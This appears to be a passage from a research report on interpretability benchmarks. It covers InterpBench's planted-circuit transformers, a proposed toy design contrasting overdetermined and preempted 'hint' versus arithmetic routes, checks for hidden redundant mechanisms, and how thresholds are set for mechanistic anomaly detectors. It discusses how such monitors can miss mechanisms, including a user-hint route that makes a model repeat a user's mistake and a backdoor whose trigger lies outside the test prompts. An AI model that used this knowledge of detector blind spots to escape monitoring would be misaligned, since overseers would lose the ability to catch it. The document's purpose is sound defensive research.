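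InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow known circuits. In 85 of them the circuit comes from a Tracr program, and the other uses a simplified version of the circuit for the John-and-Mary task. For the Tracr programs, the researchers assign each component of the compiled network to a component of a larger, untrained one. Training then combines three requirements:

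- The new network must give correct answers on ordinary inputs.
- When the researchers replace the value of one step with its value on another input, in both the circuit and the new network, the outputs must match.
- When they do the same to a component that has no assigned step, the new network's output must not change.

Gupta and colleagues added the third requirement to an earlier training method. Without it, components outside the circuit can help produce the output. In their example, a network that should compute 3x + 2 has three nodes, only one of them in the circuit. The network can be perfectly accurate and pass every test of that node while the other two still affect the output.

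The main networks in the collection passed all the replacement tests on validation data. Setting components outside the circuit to their average activations also had no effect, but setting some of them to zero did. Gupta and colleagues think this may mean that the circuits are not entirely accurate, though they note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. A network can also pass the tests even if components outside the circuit contribute a constant amount to every output.

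*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds a label for each component's function by tracing the component to the RASP program variable it implements. This gives benchmark makers a reliable list of functions. To label inputs, they could run the program and record which variables affected each output.

But each InterpBench network has only one algorithmic circuit, so the collection is of little use for testing whether a detector can distinguish competing mechanisms. Mueller suggested in 2024 that researchers build shared toy models containing overdetermination and preemption, develop methods on them, and later scale those methods up. The toy transformer of Chen and colleagues partly fits this suggestion, because its OR gate is overdetermined. However, it has no preemption and its input is always zeros, so it provides one case rather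 than a dataset.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* covers both patterns in a synthetic evaluation. In its preemption example, a lender refuses Alice a loan because of her gender, before her bad credit can have any effect. The example is a causal model with named variables, so researchers could in principle use it, or a similar one, as the program for a network.

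A benchmark could use two networks that always give the same output but differ in how they produce it. Let r be 1 if a sum equals 158 and h be 1 if the user suggests 158. Each network outputs Y = 1 if it accepts 158. The arithmetic route R and the hint route H work as follows:

Overdetermination: R = r, H = h, Y = R or H

Preemption: H = h, R = r and not H, Y = R or H

| Sum equals 158? | User suggests 158? | Output of both networks | Active with overdetermination | Active with preemption |
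|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | accept | arithmetic | arithmetic |
| no | yes | accept | hint | hint |
| yes | yes | accept | both | hint |
| no | no | reject | neither | neither |

A detector that looks only at inputs and outputs can't label the third row correctly for both networks. To check that training produced the intended difference, researchers can take an input from that row, hold R at its recorded value and set H to 0. The overdetermined network should still accept 158, and the other should reject it. This design combines the equations from the bottle example with InterpBench's training method. No published benchmark appears to contain such a pair of trained transformers.

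### Checking for unplanned redundancy

A trained network may still implement a planted mechanism more than once. InterpBench's training method replaces one component at a time, and some redundant implementations can be detected only when researchers replace several components together.

For example, suppose the overdetermined network develops two extra components, C and D, each of which is 1 only when r and h are both 1. The network computes

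Y = R or H or (C and D)

This network gives the right output on every input and passes every test that replaces one component at a time. When r and h are both 1, replacing R leaves H active, and replacing H leaves R active. Replacing C or D doesn't change the output either, because R and H are still active. On all other inputs, C and D are both 0, and switching on just one of them has no effect. But if researchers set R and H to 0 together when r and h are both 1, the network still accepts 158, whereas the program would reject it. So the removal record calculated from the program would be wrong for this network.

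Duplicates can also exist inside the units that researchers replace. In the John-and-Mary network from InterpBench, each step of the circuit corresponds to a whole layer with four attention heads. Two of these heads could do the same job, and replacing the whole layer would not reveal the duplication. A removal record for individual heads would therefore need its own measurements.

The most direct check is to remove all the planted mechanisms at once. If the network still gives the same answer, it has another route. Benchmark designers can look for that route with the method of Gong and colleagues, treating the planted mechanisms as the main group. In this example, removing C or D changes the output once R and H are off, so the method would find both. The search might miss them if it tests each component only as a possible replacement for the group. The designers can then add the route to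 the list of mechanisms or retrain the network with replacements that involve several components.

Showing that the planted circuit works by itself is not enough, because one route into an OR gate can reproduce the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that interventions on single components can rule out such incomplete circuits in a simple OR network. When both routes are active, switching one off leaves the real network's output at 1, but the output of a circuit containing only that route drops to 0. Single interventions are not enough in the network with C and D. For larger networks, the paper describes finding a sufficient set of interventions as an open problem.

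The result of a check can also depend on what replaces the original activations. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared circuits of equal size in ten InterpBench networks and on four tasks in pretrained language models. The comparison used a faithfulness score, which measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's output distribution. The paper examined how often the circuit with the better score matched fewer of the model's answers on new prompts.

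In one InterpBench network, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with versions in which they had swapped some connections. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 1.1% of comparisons when they replaced activations outside the circuit with those from other prompts, and in 71.7% when they replaced them with zeros. In the wrong rankings with zeros, the higher-ranked circuit's rate of agreement with the model's answers was on average 61 percentage points lower than the other circuit's. InterpBench's training and the test on new prompts both use activations from other inputs, so poor results with zeros are not surprising. But when Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected wrong rankings, 96 reversed, which is good evidence that the replacements themselves contributed to the errors.

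A benchmark should therefore specify the replacement used for each removal record and repeat the check with at least one other kind of replacement. If the results differ, the affected inputs should be labelled "unknown", even though the researchers wrote the program.

### From a graded label to an alarm

A detector either raises an alarm or doesn't, however detailed the labels are. A safety team therefore needs a threshold, which it can set by weighing the harm of a missed anomaly against the harm of a false alarm.

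Suppose p is the probability that an answer needs attention, a miss costs M, and a false alarm costs F. Raising an alarm has the lower expected cost if

p × M > (1 − p) × F

or, equivalently, if p is greater than F/(F + M). If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. A team that only wants to sort answers for later study might choose 50%. A benchmark that published only the alarms at one threshold would be of little use to the other team.

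The probability must also be right for the inputs the detector will receive in use. Suppose a detector catches 90% of anomalous inputs and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. If half of a benchmark's inputs are anomalous, about 99% of the detector's alarms are correct. If only one input in 10,000 is anomalous in use, a million inputs will produce 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms are correct. Reviewing them is then worthwhile only if missing an anomaly is more than 111 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

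It is hard to correct for this in advance. *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* defines a task in which researchers training a detector do not know which untrusted inputs are anomalous, because if they did, they could train a classifier on the labels. Graded labels would have to remain hidden for the same reason. Developers could choose a threshold using networks with planted mechanisms, but they would still have to estimate how common anomalies are in the system they want to monitor.

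The threshold applies to the probability that an answer needs attention, not to a mechanism's share. Suppose in another case the arithmetic rules give 158 a lead of 4.5 logits and the hint adds 0.5. The hint's share is 10%, and the model would have given the same answer without it. But on a harder sum, where the rules give the right answer a lead of only 0.3 logits, the same hint mechanism could make the model repeat a user's mistake. An alarm that required a share of at least 20% would not go off on the easy sum, so the team would miss a chance to discover the mechanism before it did any harm.

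Researchers can test whether a mechanism with a small share of one answer matters by removing it on other inputs and counting how often the answer changes. If the answer changes on 30 of 1,000 prompts, the mechanism probably deserves attention despite its small share of the original answer. A benchmark could record this count alongside the share and describe the prompts used, because a different selection could give a very different count. The count may still miss a mechanism that determines the answer only in rare situations, such as a backdoor whose trigger is not among the test prompts.

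This might produce an alarm for almost every answer, since many unusual mechanisms contribute a little and most are harmless. That would be a serious problem if every alarm blocked an answer, but a team can use one threshold for blocking answers and another for investigating the model. In the easy-sum example, 158 is correct, so there is no reason to withhold it. Investigating the hint mechanism once may still be worthwhile, but further alarms about the same small contribution would add little information.
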